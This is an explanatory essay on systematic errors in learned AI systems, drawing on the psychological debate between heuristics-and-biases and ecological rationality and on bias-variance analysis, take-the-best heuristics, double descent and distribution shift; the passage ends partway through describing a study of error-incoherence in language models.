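# Systematic errors of learned AI systems: which can be fixed by training and which reflect the task environment

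## What counts as a systematic error, and how do psychologists explain it?

A learned AI system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data. Developers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the function's outputs score well on examples. Language models, which produce text, and image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, are both made this way. All such systems make mistakes, and some of these are systematic errors, which recur in the same direction on the same kind of input. For example, a model that adds long columns of figures makes a systematic error if its totals are nearly always too low, but is just unreliable if they are sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

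People who build or rely on learned AI systems want to know whether different training would remove a given error or whether even the best possible learner would make it. Psychologists have argued over a similar question about people since the 1970s. According to the heuristics-and-biases account, people judge by mental shortcuts that lead them away from logic and probability. According to the rival account, ecological rationality, many of the supposed mistakes come from strategies that suit the environment in which people normally use them. The two camps agree on more of the facts than their tone suggests, but they disagree about what makes an answer wrong, and the same difficulty arises with AI systems.

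### Errors and norms

We need a standard, or norm, to call an answer wrong. If a child sees a 2 and a 3 and writes 23, the answer is wrong as a sum but right as a way of joining the digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* points out that psychologists who study arithmetic have to presume that people are trying to add, rather than join digits or send a coded message. The entry also separates the standard from the advice one would give a particular learner, since a good teacher trains children and adults differently even though the same arithmetic applies to both.

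A norm can be a rule of probability, an answer key or success in the world, and changing the norm can turn an error into a correct answer. Suppose that in a certain town, rain follows one kind of morning cloud seven times in ten. A forecaster who must say either "rain" or "dry" does best by saying "rain" every time she sees that cloud. She will be wrong on thirty in every hundred such days, always by predicting rain on a dry day. Her error is systematic, but practice with the same clouds cannot remove it, because rain follows them only some of the time. Statisticians call this irreducible error, the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information available. A barometer might reduce it by giving her more information. A different norm would remove it. If she may answer "seventy per cent" and is judged on whether her stated chances match the frequencies, she makes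 no error.

### The heuristics-and-biases account

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who founded the heuristics-and-biases program, took their standard for correct judgment from logic and probability theory. They used errors to infer the mechanisms behind people's judgments, much as vision researchers use optical illusions to learn how vision works.

Their best-known case is the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave students a sketch of a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and marched against nuclear power. They asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description cannot be more probable. In symbols, $P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$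 for any events $A$ and $B$, dependent or not. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% chose the longer description. Tversky and Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy.

They explained it by the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how well it resembles their picture of the case. Linda seems more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller. In a version with eight statements to rank, the average ranking by probability correlated at 0.98 with the average ranking by resemblance, which came from a separate group of students.

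Most students still favored the conjunction when Tversky and Kahneman tried to keep them from reading "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". The students may have read it that way originally, and if so, they broke no rule. When students rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, 82% gave the conjunction the higher rating. When the plain statement became "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the conjunction higher. When asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the conjunction. Training in statistics helped only when the overlap between the two statements was easy to see. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the rating scale, but doctoral students in decision science did hardly better than novices when the two statements were listed among six others.

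A dice game makes a purely verbal explanation even harder to defend, because players could recognise the better bet without interpreting the word "probable". The die had four green faces and two red ones, and players won $25 if the sequence they had picked appeared in twenty rolls. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so anyone who won with the longer would also have won with the shorter. The chance of the sequence starting at any given roll is 6/729 for the shorter and 4/729 for the longer. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money bet on the longer sequence, which contains more green, the die's more common colour.

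The other standard example is base-rate neglect. A base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the particular case. *Ending the Rationality Wars*, by Samuels, Stich and Bishop, describes a 1973 experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky told one group that a set of personality sketches came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that the numbers were reversed. Both groups then judged the chance that the person in a given sketch was an engineer.

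Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, determines how far apart the two groups' answers should be. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than the other. If a sketch is four times as common among engineers as among lawyers, the odds that the person is an engineer are $4 \times 30/70$ in one group and $4 \times 70/30$ in the other, which gives probabilities of about 63% and 90%. But the two groups gave nearly the same answers. One sketch, of a man called Dick, gave no clue to his profession, so the right answers were 30% and 70%, but the median answer in both groups was 50%.

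The same mistake turns up in medicine. A team led by Casscells, in a 1978 study that Samuels and colleagues also describe, asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test with a false positive rate of 5%. How likely is it that someone who tests positive has the disease? The question leaves out how often the test catches a real case. Suppose it always does. Then

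$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.02.$$

Counting people gives the same result. Among a thousand people, one sick person and about fifty healthy ones test positive, so roughly one in 51 people who test positive, or 2%, has the disease. Only 18% of the Harvard group gave an answer close to 2%. Another 45% said 95%, the figure you get by subtracting the false positive rate from 100% and ignoring how rare the disease is.

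### The ecological account

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has led the opposition to this programme since about 1990. In his memoir *The rationality wars* (2024), he traces his position to Herbert Simon, the theorist of bounded rationality, who compared the mind and its environment to the blades of a pair of scissors. To explain behaviour, one has to study both and how they fit together. Simon also illustrated this idea with an ant whose path across a beach looks erratic until one notices the uneven ground, an example retold in *Rationality wars* (Hortal, 2025).

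Gigerenzer draws a different norm from this. A strategy is rational to the degree that it fits the structure of its environment, and consistency with the axioms of probability matters only so far as it helps. A bird that picks insects off leaves does well in a meadow where few insects fly and badly where most of them do, so how good its technique is depends on the meadow. On this view, many so-called biases are functional. Gigerenzer's examples include framing effects, where people respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. If a surgeon says "nine in ten survive" rather than "one in ten dies", the wording may be meant to reassure, and a patient who reacts to it is responding to what the surgeon implies. Under a norm that treats the two sentences as equivalent, the patient's reaction is an error.

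The ecological account needs a measure of fit. One is cue validity, which is how often a cue points to the right answer in a given environment, among the cases where it points to any answer. Ease of recall is such a cue. Hortal notes that Tversky and Kahneman granted in 1973 that it is a valid guide to frequency, since people usually recall common things more easily than rare ones. But one can find questions where it fails. Students estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel end in "ing", and their median answer was 13.4. Another group estimated how many have "n" in the sixth place, and their median was 4.7, even though this class includes all the "ing" words. It is easier to think of words by the ending "ing" than by a single letter in the sixth place.

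The more often everyday questions resemble this one, the more we can learn from such a result about everyday judgment. *Cognitive Illusion Controversy* adopts Simon's rule that researchers should study a mind under conditions representative of those in which it usually operates. If researchers pick questions because a shortcut fails on them, the answers can show how the shortcut fails but not how often. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged this limitation of their own problems, which they had designed to produce conjunction errors.

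Gigerenzer also disputes the norm itself. In 1991 he argued that most of the alleged errors do not violate probability theory. Frequentists define probability as long-run relative frequency, so for them a single event, such as Linda's being a bank teller, has no probability that people could misjudge. He adds that "probable" in ordinary speech can mean "plausible" or "supported by evidence". He also thinks the axioms give little guidance outside what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, where one knows every possible state and consequence in advance.

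### What happens when the question is about frequencies

If the word "probable" causes the error, asking about numbers of people should remove it. Tversky and Kahneman had already tried something close to this in 1983, when they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of the students, 65% gave the higher figure to the second, narrower group. When the question was changed to "how many of the 100 participants", the error rate fell to 25%. Cosmides and Tooby, two evolutionary psychologists, later rewrote the Harvard disease problem using numbers of people, with one American in a thousand ill and fifty of every thousand healthy people testing positive, and 76% of their participants got it right.

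These effects are large, but their cause is less clear. The rewritten disease problem also stated that the test catches every real case and that the sample was random, both of which participants had to guess in the original. In the health survey, students who were given percentages but first estimated how many of the men were over 55 made the error only 31% of the time, so attention to the second class helped nearly as much as frequencies did. With both changes, the rate was 11%. Cosmides, Tooby and Gigerenzer think that human reasoning evolved to work with frequencies, while Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting individuals helps people see that one group lies inside another.

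*On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1996) describes a test that separates these explanations. Stanford students imagined 1,000 women who fit Linda's description and estimated either how many were bank tellers or how many were feminist bank tellers. If asking for frequencies prevents the error, the estimates should respect the rule even when no student sees both questions. If seeing the overlap between the categories prevents it, the error should return. The error did return, with a typical estimate of "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers. In another group, which answered both questions, 64% followed the rule. There were only a hundred students in all, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that frequency questions make the fallacy vanish. Gigerenzer objects that no individual in such a design has contradicted himself.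 Kahneman and Tversky reply that the same reasoning would dismiss a drug trial because no patient took both drugs.

The two sides interpret the same data on base rates in opposite ways. Gigerenzer and his colleagues let participants draw the engineer and lawyer sketches from an urn, so that they saw the random sampling for themselves, and he reports that the neglect largely disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky point out that answers for all six informative sketches in that study still differed from the Bayesian value by 6.6 to 15.5 percentage points, always towards the stereotype. They conclude from the literature that people underweight base rates but do not ignore them, which seems fair to both sets of results. They also cite an experiment by Gluck and Bower in which participants diagnosed 250 imaginary patients and were told the correct diagnosis after each one. One disease was three times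 as common as the other. Even after all this feedback, participants judged how often each symptom went with the rare disease as if the two diseases were equally common.

In their reply, Kahneman and Tversky criticize Gigerenzer most sharply for refusing to judge single-event probabilities, a refusal they call "normative agnosticism". They ask whether he would also excuse a speaker who gives a 99% chance both to an event and to its opposite. They add that the conjunction rule needs no theory of probability, because if Linda is a feminist bank teller, she is a bank teller.

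In 2002 the philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop tried to reconcile the two sides by separating each side's core claims from its rhetoric. Heuristics-and-biases had two core claims: that on many problems, intuitive judgments about uncertainty regularly depart from the proper norms, and that heuristics such as representativeness explain many of the departures. The bleaker claim, that people without training have only faulty heuristics to work with, went beyond the evidence, and the researchers credited with it had rejected it in their more careful writing. The other side's core claim, which is compatible with the first two, was that some of our mental mechanisms do follow the laws of probability when the information comes as frequencies.

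This reconciliation is a persuasive account of how people behave, and it fits the experiments on frequencies well. Gigerenzer objects that the camps disagree about what good reasoning is, not just about how much of it people do, and he is right that the reconciliation leaves this open. His best evidence is a search through more than a thousand articles, with Arkes and Hertwig, that found almost nothing to show that people who violate the axioms end up poorer, sicker or otherwise worse off. But studies that never looked for such harm could hardly have found it, and the dice players' choice did leave them worse off. The dispute is easier to handle for a machine than for the human mind in general, because whoever tests a model can say which norm the test uses and ask whether the model's training ever rewarded it.

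### How developers make a language model

A language model starts out as a base model, the product of *pretraining*. Developers collect an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower it. If $q(w \mid c)$ is the share of cases in the text in which token $w$ follows context $c$, and $p(w \mid c)$ is the model's prediction, then the average penalty for that context, $-\sum_w q(w \mid c)\log p(w \mid c)$, is lowest when $p = q$. An ideal base model would therefore reproduce the frequencies of its text, including common mistakes, and would be accurate only to the extent that the text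 is.

A base model continues text, so when given an exam question, it may well write another question instead of an answer. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training the model, with the same prediction method, on written examples of instructions and good responses. Then people or other models compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one, and the developers train the model to produce responses that would win such comparisons. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a scored task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Each step has its own scoring rule, and a response that raters like can differ from both the most probable continuation and a true answer.

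Developers produce *reasoning models* through another use of reinforcement learning. They let the model write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and reward it mostly on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics with a known solution or code that must pass tests. Over many attempts, chains that lead to correct results become more frequent, including ones that break a problem into parts or go back over an earlier step. The reward often depends only on the final answer, so a faulty chain that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one.

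For a machine, the *training environment* is the data it learned from and the rule that scored its outputs. The *test environment* is the inputs it is tested on and the scoring used to count its errors. Simon warned that part of what we call the environment may lie inside the organism, since limits of memory and computation constrain it as much as the terrain does. Here, the environment includes only the data and the scoring rule, and the model's size and design belong to the learner.

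An answer can be the best one possible in the training environment and still be wrong in the test environment. Suppose that in a model's training text, authors who introduce a character like Linda nearly always go on to mention her activism. A base model that gives a high probability to the word "feminist" has learned its text correctly. But if a tester treats that preference as a judgment about which statement is more probable, and scores it by the conjunction rule, the model has committed the conjunction fallacy. Researchers have since given the Linda problem to real language models. The error reflects the environment, but training may still remove it, because developers can change which answer is best by changing the data or the scoring. The forecaster who relies on clouds, however, won't improve with more mornings of practice unless she gets a new source of information.

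### Three meanings of "bias"

Psychologists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the word "bias" to mean different things. A *cognitive bias* is a shift in judgment caused by a feature of the question that is irrelevant under the norm used to assess the answer. For example, a language model has a cognitive bias if it picks an option more often when that option is listed first.

*Statistical bias* is the difference between a learner's average prediction, taken over many training samples from the same source, and the truth. If $\hat f_D(x)$ is the prediction for input $x$ after training on sample $D$, and $f(x)$ is the true value, the bias at $x$ is $\mathbb{E}_D[\hat f_D(x)] - f(x)$. The variance is the spread of the predictions around their average. A learner with some bias can predict better than an unbiased one if it has less variance.

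*Inductive bias* is a learner's built-in preference among explanations that fit the data equally well. After 1, 2, 4, the next number may be 8, if each number doubles the last, or 7, if the steps grow by one. Both rules fit the data, and a learner with no preference among such rules would have no basis for predicting any case it had not already seen. A program that draws only straight lines has a strong inductive bias. It will also have statistical bias when the true relation is curved, because it will fit a straight line however many samples it gets. It has no cognitive bias, because it takes in only numbers and so cannot be affected by how a question is worded.

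## When does a biased learner predict better than an unbiased one?

Statistical bias is how far a learner's average prediction over many training samples is from the truth, but developers train a model on only one sample. With that sample, an unbiased learner's prediction can be far off, and a biased learner with less variance may come closer to the truth.

### The parts of a prediction error

Suppose that the outcome for an input $x$ is $Y = f(x) + \varepsilon$. Here $f(x)$ is the true average outcome, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ that nothing in $x$ helps to predict. A learner trained on sample $D$ predicts $\hat f_D(x)$. Write $\bar f(x)$ for the average of its predictions over all training samples of the same size. Its error on a new case is then

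$$Y - \hat f_D(x) = \varepsilon + \big(f(x) - \bar f(x)\big) + \big(\bar f(x) - \hat f_D(x)\big).$$

Now square both sides and average over the noise and the training samples. The cross products average out to zero, because the noise in a new case has mean zero and is independent of the training sample, and because the predictions deviate from their own average by zero on average. What remains is

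$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \hat f_D(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\bar f(x) - f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat f_D(x) - \bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{irreducible error}}.$$

Training can reduce both bias and variance. More data of the same kind usually lowers the variance, but it cannot fix the bias of a learner that is too rigid. To lower that bias, developers have to change the learner, for example by letting it fit curves, but this often raises the variance. No amount of training lowers $\sigma^2$ while the inputs stay the same.

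The users of a model never see its variance across training samples. They see one trained model. If its sample happened to overstate some relationship, the model will make the same mistake in the same direction every day, and only retraining on a fresh sample would reveal that the mistake was an accident. (The spread across repeated runs of one model is a separate quantity.)

### Taking half of the average

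A biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Suppose a quantity has a true mean of 1, and observations scatter around it with variance 4. Someone who doesn't know the mean could estimate it with the average of $n$ observations, which is unbiased and has variance $4/n$. She could instead use half that average. This estimate is 0.5 on average, so its squared bias is 0.25, but its variance is only a quarter as large, $1/n$.

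| Observations | Error of the average | Error of half the average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.25 + 0.0025 ≈ 0.25 |

With 4 observations, the biased estimate has half the error of the unbiased one. With 12 the errors are equal, and with 400 the biased estimate's error is about 25 times as large. If she were predicting the next observation instead of the mean, every error in the table would increase by 4, whichever estimate she used.

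Halving helps at $n = 4$ only because the true mean is small. For a true mean $\mu$, the halved estimate has an error of $\mu^2/4 + 1/4$, which is below 1 only if $\mu$ is within about 1.73 of zero. If the mean were 10, the error would be 25.25. Halving the average relies on the assumption that the mean is near zero, and it improves the estimate when that assumption is roughly right and there are too few data to improve on it.

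She could also shrink the average less as data come in, by multiplying it by $n/(n+4)$. This keeps half of the average at 4 observations and 99% of it at 400. Her error at 400 is 0.0099, slightly better than the plain average. Bayesian statisticians derive this factor from a prior (a belief held before seeing the data) that the mean is near zero, with variance 1. Ridge regression, a common statistical method, shrinks the weights of a linear formula in much the same way.

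Simple rules of thumb can be seen as the extreme case of a biased learner. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026), which builds an AI agent partly on such rules, mentions a line of work that treats them as Bayesian inference with infinitely strong priors. Data cannot change an infinitely strong prior, so a rule that predicts very well from four observations may do no better with four thousand. Priors can also be learned instead of made by hand. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a model that acquires its prior from realistic tasks.

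*Statistical foundations of ecological rationality* (Brighton, 2020) uses real data to compare two ways of guessing where a burglar in Baltimore County lived from the locations of his 15 burglaries. One took the average location. The other scored every point on the map by adding up a probability for each crime, which declined with distance from that crime. Given all 15 crimes, the probability map found the home almost exactly, while the average location was about 1.5 km off. Given fewer than nine, the average location was closer, because the probability map's answer depended heavily on which crimes were included. This is only one offender, and the variance at 15 crimes has to be zero because there is only one way to draw 15 crimes out of 15.

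### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that people's heuristics work for this statistical reason. Psychologists had mostly explained heuristics as a way to save effort by giving up some accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton claim that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate even when getting and processing it takes no effort. They call this a less-is-more effect.

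The main example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two objects scores higher on some scale, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. It uses yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a soccer team in the top league. The first step is to calculate each cue's validity, $v = R/(R+W)$, where $R$ and $W$ are the numbers of training pairs in which the cue points to the right and wrong object. If two cities differ on the soccer cue in 50 training pairs, and the cue points to the larger city in 45 of them, its validity is 0.9. A university cue that is right in 60 of 80 such pairs has a validity of 0.75.

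For a new pair of cities, take-the-best checks the cues in order, from most to least valid. If neither city has a top-league team, the soccer cue doesn't distinguish them, so the rule moves on to the university cue. If only one city has a university, the rule picks that city and ignores the remaining cues, even if they all favour the other city. When the ignored cues are right, the rule always errs towards the city favoured by the higher-ranked cue, so its design produces systematic errors.

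Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best in 1999 on 20 data sets from fields such as biology, economics and sociology. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They compared it with multiple regression, which gives every cue the weight that best fits the training data, and tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each object. Regression fitted the training data better than either simple rule but did worst on new pairs. Take-the-best did best on new pairs, although it looked up only 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for the other two. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

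The simple methods' advantage over regression looks smaller in the exact figures, which Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010) give in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*. After training on half of each data set, regression got 68% of the new pairs right, tallying 69% and take-the-best 71%. But regression had received only yes-or-no versions of cues that were often numbers. When regression and take-the-best used the full numbers, they tied at 76%. Naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from all the cues as if they were independent, reached 73% on the yes-or-no versions. These results support ignoring the dependencies between cues more than they support ignoring all cues but one.

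Regression may be too weak a comparison. In 2003 a team led by Chater compared take-the-best on the city problem with a three-layer neural network, a program that builds decision trees, and two methods that judge a new case by its similarity to stored ones. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the training set held up to 40% of the cities, and did worse than them when it held more. Brighton later objected that the test had included the training cities, which favours a method that memorises. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best predicted best at every sample size. However, the five other methods that Gigerenzer and Brighton plot for this test don't include the three-layer network. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) adds tests on house prices, the biodiversity of Galápagos islands and the lifespans of mammals. Take-the-best predicted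 best at most or all sample sizes in each, but these are all small data sets.

Take-the-best's advantage comes from ignoring dependencies between cues, as a comparison with one of its five rivals shows. This rival is a version of take-the-best that accounts for dependencies by working out how valid each cue is when the earlier cues have failed to decide. It fits the training data better, but its accuracy on new cities drops to the level of the other rivals. The cues in the city data are correlated, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.54. But with so few cities, estimates of the dependencies vary so much from sample to sample that using them lowers accuracy on new cities.

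Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed two environments whose true pattern they knew so that they could measure bias and variance directly. In the first, every cue was as strongly related to the answer as it could be, and the cues differed only in how many pairs they separated. Take-the-best beat the version that tracks dependencies in this environment. It lost in the second, where the cues were uncorrelated and their validity fell off steeply. Take-the-best was unbiased in both environments, and variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in performance. The paper's cleanest experiments are therefore about a restricted learner with no statistical bias, although its subtitle is "Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences."

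### When less information is enough

Gigerenzer and Brighton expect simple rules to win when observations are few or noisy, since variance then makes up most of the error. Take-the-best does well when cues are redundant, because the later ones would mostly repeat the first. If the cues' proper weights fall off steeply, as in 8, 4, 2, 1, the later cues together can never outweigh an earlier one, so take-the-best gives the same answers as a weighted sum. Tallying does well when a linear formula explains at most half of the variation in the outcome, when there are no more than ten objects per cue, and when the cues are correlated.

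Critics have replied that take-the-best is simple only once its cues have been ranked, and that ranking them is complex. Ranking nine cues on 83 German cities takes 30,627 comparisons, by Juslin and Persson's count. Katsikopoulos and colleagues therefore tried training sets of only two to ten objects, on 19 of the 20 data sets. With full numerical cues, take-the-best reached 74% after seven objects, close to the 76% it reached with half the data. Regression with the same cues needed nine objects to overtake even tallying. The ranking mattered surprisingly little, since its closeness to the true order correlated with accuracy at no more than 0.2. Knowing which way each cue points mattered more, for example that cities with high unemployment tend to have more homelessness. Two objects were enough to get a cue's direction right about 60% of the time, and ten were enough for 80%.

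### Models with more parameters than data

To explain overfitting, Gigerenzer and Brighton invented a town whose daily temperature follows a cubic curve over the year. They fitted polynomials to samples of 30 noisy observations. A quadratic is biased because it cannot match a cubic curve, while a polynomial of degree 10 can match it exactly. The quadratic still predicted better, because the degree-10 polynomial also fitted the noise. They concluded that a general-purpose learner with many adjustable parameters is likely to predict badly when data are sparse. By this reasoning, a neural network with more parameters than training examples should predict badly.

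In practice such networks often predict well. Belkin and colleagues described this pattern, called double descent, in 2019. As a model gets more parameters, its error on new cases falls and then rises, as in the textbook account, but it falls again once the model has far more parameters than it needs to fit every training example exactly. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with data from a cubic curve. A polynomial of degree 3 predicts well, one of degree 20 predicts badly, and one of degree 1,000 predicts well again. Bias falls throughout, while variance rises to a peak and then falls.

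The reason is probably the fitting procedure. Suppose a model predicts the sum of two weights, $a + b$, and has a single training example with the value 2. The pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (100, −98) all fit it perfectly. A procedure that starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the squared error will change them equally and stop at (1, 1), the smallest pair that fits. A model with barely enough parameters has only one exact fit, which must follow the noise even if that takes enormous weights. A model with many more parameters has countless exact fits, and the usual procedures tend to arrive at a smooth one. This effect, which Dubova and colleagues call implicit regularization, acts much like shrinkage but is not explicitly built into the model.

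Double descent refutes the rule of thumb that more parameters mean more variance, but it doesn't affect the decomposition of error, which follows from algebra. A huge network still has an inductive bias, but much of it comes from the training procedure, so counting parameters doesn't reveal it. In the 2025 paper, Gigerenzer and his co-authors even accept that extremely complex models can extract reliable information from few observations, which is hard to reconcile with the 2009 warning. They leave open how well such models do in entirely new settings.

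Abundant data weaken the case for simple rules further. In the halving example, variance shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate, but the bias stays at 0.25. A common word or well-known fact appears far more than 83 times in a language model's training data, so a built-in simplification mainly makes predictions about it less accurate. However, only observations that bear on the question count towards the sample size, and there can be very few of them even in an enormous body of text.

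### Data about the future

The ecological camp answers that people lack observations from the future. Brighton argues that markets, banks and customers change, so a long record of their past behavior may be a poor guide to what they do next. One of his examples is a test of investment rules by DeMiguel and colleagues. They gave 14 sophisticated methods ten years of stock data at a time to plan the following month's portfolio, and compared them with dividing the money equally among the available funds. Over seven investment problems, equal division ranked first of the 15 methods on one measure of risk-adjusted return, fifth on another, and second on how little trading it required.

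Another of Gigerenzer's examples is a shop manager's rule that a customer who has bought nothing for about nine months is gone. Wübben and Wangenheim compared such rules with a statistical model fitted to 40 weeks of purchases, and used the next 40 weeks to check the predictions. The managers' rules classified 83% of clothing customers correctly, against the model's 75%. For airline customers the figures were 77% and 74%, and for music customers both scored 77%. The model had its own fixed assumptions about how often people buy and when they stop, so the result is weak evidence about flexible learners. Gigerenzer has claimed in a lecture that simple rules also predict better than machine-learning algorithms on average across 60 studies. But by his own account the question that matters is which kind of environment a developer is in, and she can't determine that from an average.

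Brighton also cites Haldane and Madouros, who studied 8,500 American banks, 442 of which had failed. A single measure of liquidity predicted failures better than a standard set of five indicators, as long as they estimated the models from small samples of banks. This is stronger evidence that simple models help when data are scarce than that they help when the world changes. In the tests on investors and customers, the models did predict later outcomes from earlier data, but those tests don't separate the two explanations either.

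*Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separates them mathematically. Suppose a hospital gives a certain blood test only to patients who already look very ill. A flexible model trained on its records may learn that risk jumps when a result is on file. That jump disappears at a hospital that tests everyone. The true relationship in each hospital is the sum of a linear part $\ell$, which both share, and a nonlinear remainder, $g_s$ in the training hospital and $g_t$ in the new one. Assume also that patients' recorded data have the same distribution in both hospitals.

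In the simplest case the new bend has the same shape but a different size, $g_t = a\,g_s$. Write $\|g_s\|^2$ for the average squared size of the original bend. Beyond the irreducible error, a model that has learned only the straight line $\ell$ has an error of $a^2\|g_s\|^2$ in the new hospital, and a model that has learned $\ell + g_s$ has an error of $(1-a)^2\|g_s\|^2$. The straight line therefore predicts better whenever $a < 1/2$, that is, when less than half of the bend remains in the new hospital.

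Sample size does not appear in this result. Both models have learned their patterns perfectly, and a million more records from the first hospital would change nothing. The flexible model is unbiased in its training environment and biased in the new one, because the truth it was aiming at has moved. With finite data the flexible model usually has more variance as well, and under some further assumptions the threshold rises to

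$$\frac12 + \frac{V_F - V_L}{2\|g_s\|^2},$$

where $V_F$ and $V_L$ are the variances of the flexible and the linear model. If the bend has an average squared size of 1 and the flexible model's variance is higher by 0.4, the straight line wins until 70% of the bend carries over.

This supports the ecological answer more firmly than the experiments do, but it also narrows it. Lin and colleagues offer a theory and no new data, and they specify where it fails. If the bend is the same everywhere, leaving it out is underfitting. If the part that changes between hospitals is itself a straight line, the linear model will learn it and get no protection. And if developers have records from many hospitals, a flexible learner can keep the bends that recur and drop the rest, so simplicity is mainly a precaution for those who have seen only one environment. Lin and colleagues advise testing a model on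 an entire unseen hospital or period. A random split of one hospital's records would make the flexible model look better because it had learned the local bend.

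## How can one tell where a model's error comes from?

When a flexible risk model fails at a new hospital, its developers can look for the cause by comparing that hospital with the original one. With most errors, though, nobody knows in advance where to look. The cause may be the training, the model's design, the question or the answer key, and each calls for a different remedy.

### Five sources of error

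Suppose an app that identifies mushrooms from photographs regularly mistakes a poisonous species for its edible lookalike. The table lists five possible explanations and how each psychological account would classify the error.

| Source | In the mushroom app | Heuristics-and-biases | Ecological rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training signal that developers can change | Amateurs labelled the training photos and confused the two species | A bias, because the answers are false whatever taught them | A good adaptation to a badly made environment |
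| Architecture or computing limits | The app shrinks every photo until the ridges on the stem disappear | A bias, caused by a shortcut that saves effort | A reasonable strategy, if these limits allow nothing better |
| Missing information | The species differ only in the colour of their spores, which no photo shows | No bias, if the app gives the right probabilities | No fault in the strategy |
| Mismatch between training and test environment | The edible species was far more common where the app learned than where hikers use it | A bias, from a shortcut that usually works | A good strategy outside the environment it fits |
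| A faulty norm | The expert who labelled the test photos was wrong | No bias, once someone corrects the key | An alleged error of the kind Gigerenzer expects to find often |

The two camps developed their views for people, so the last two columns extend what they wrote. In the rows on training, architecture and mismatch, they would disagree about whether to call the error a bias, but a developer could apply the same remedy either way. Their disagreement can matter more in the last row. Both camps would correct a mistake in an answer key, but if the norm is a rule of probability, Kahneman and Tversky would keep it, while Gigerenzer would ask whether breaking it does any harm.

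The sources can also overlap. For example, the developers could fix the mismatch by adding training photos from the region where hikers use the app.

### Asking the same question many times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a model's wrong answers vary from one attempt to the next, its developers can improve its accuracy by averaging several attempts, without retraining it, but averaging won't help if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

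Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement. They split a model's error into squared bias and variance, as in the standard decomposition, but took the variance across repeated runs of one trained model. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i\right)},$$

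where $i$ runs over the questions. It is 0 if the model always gives the same answers and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency.

Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can be worked out for a single question whose right answer is A. Each reply is written as a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other, and its error is the sum of the squared differences from the right reply. A model that always picks B has an error of 2, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that picks A half the time and B half the time has an average error of 1, split evenly between bias and variance, so it scores 0.5. A model that picks B once in thirty tries and A otherwise scores about 0.97. When a model picks only one wrong option, its error-incoherence on that question equals its share of right answers. The score therefore rises as the model improves,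 even if all its remaining errors are still B.

Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the measure based on the probabilities that models assign to the answer options, and other versions gave similar results. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general-knowledge exam questions), questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench Verified (500 programming problems scored by automatic tests). They collected at least 30 answers per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples placed before it, three times per set.

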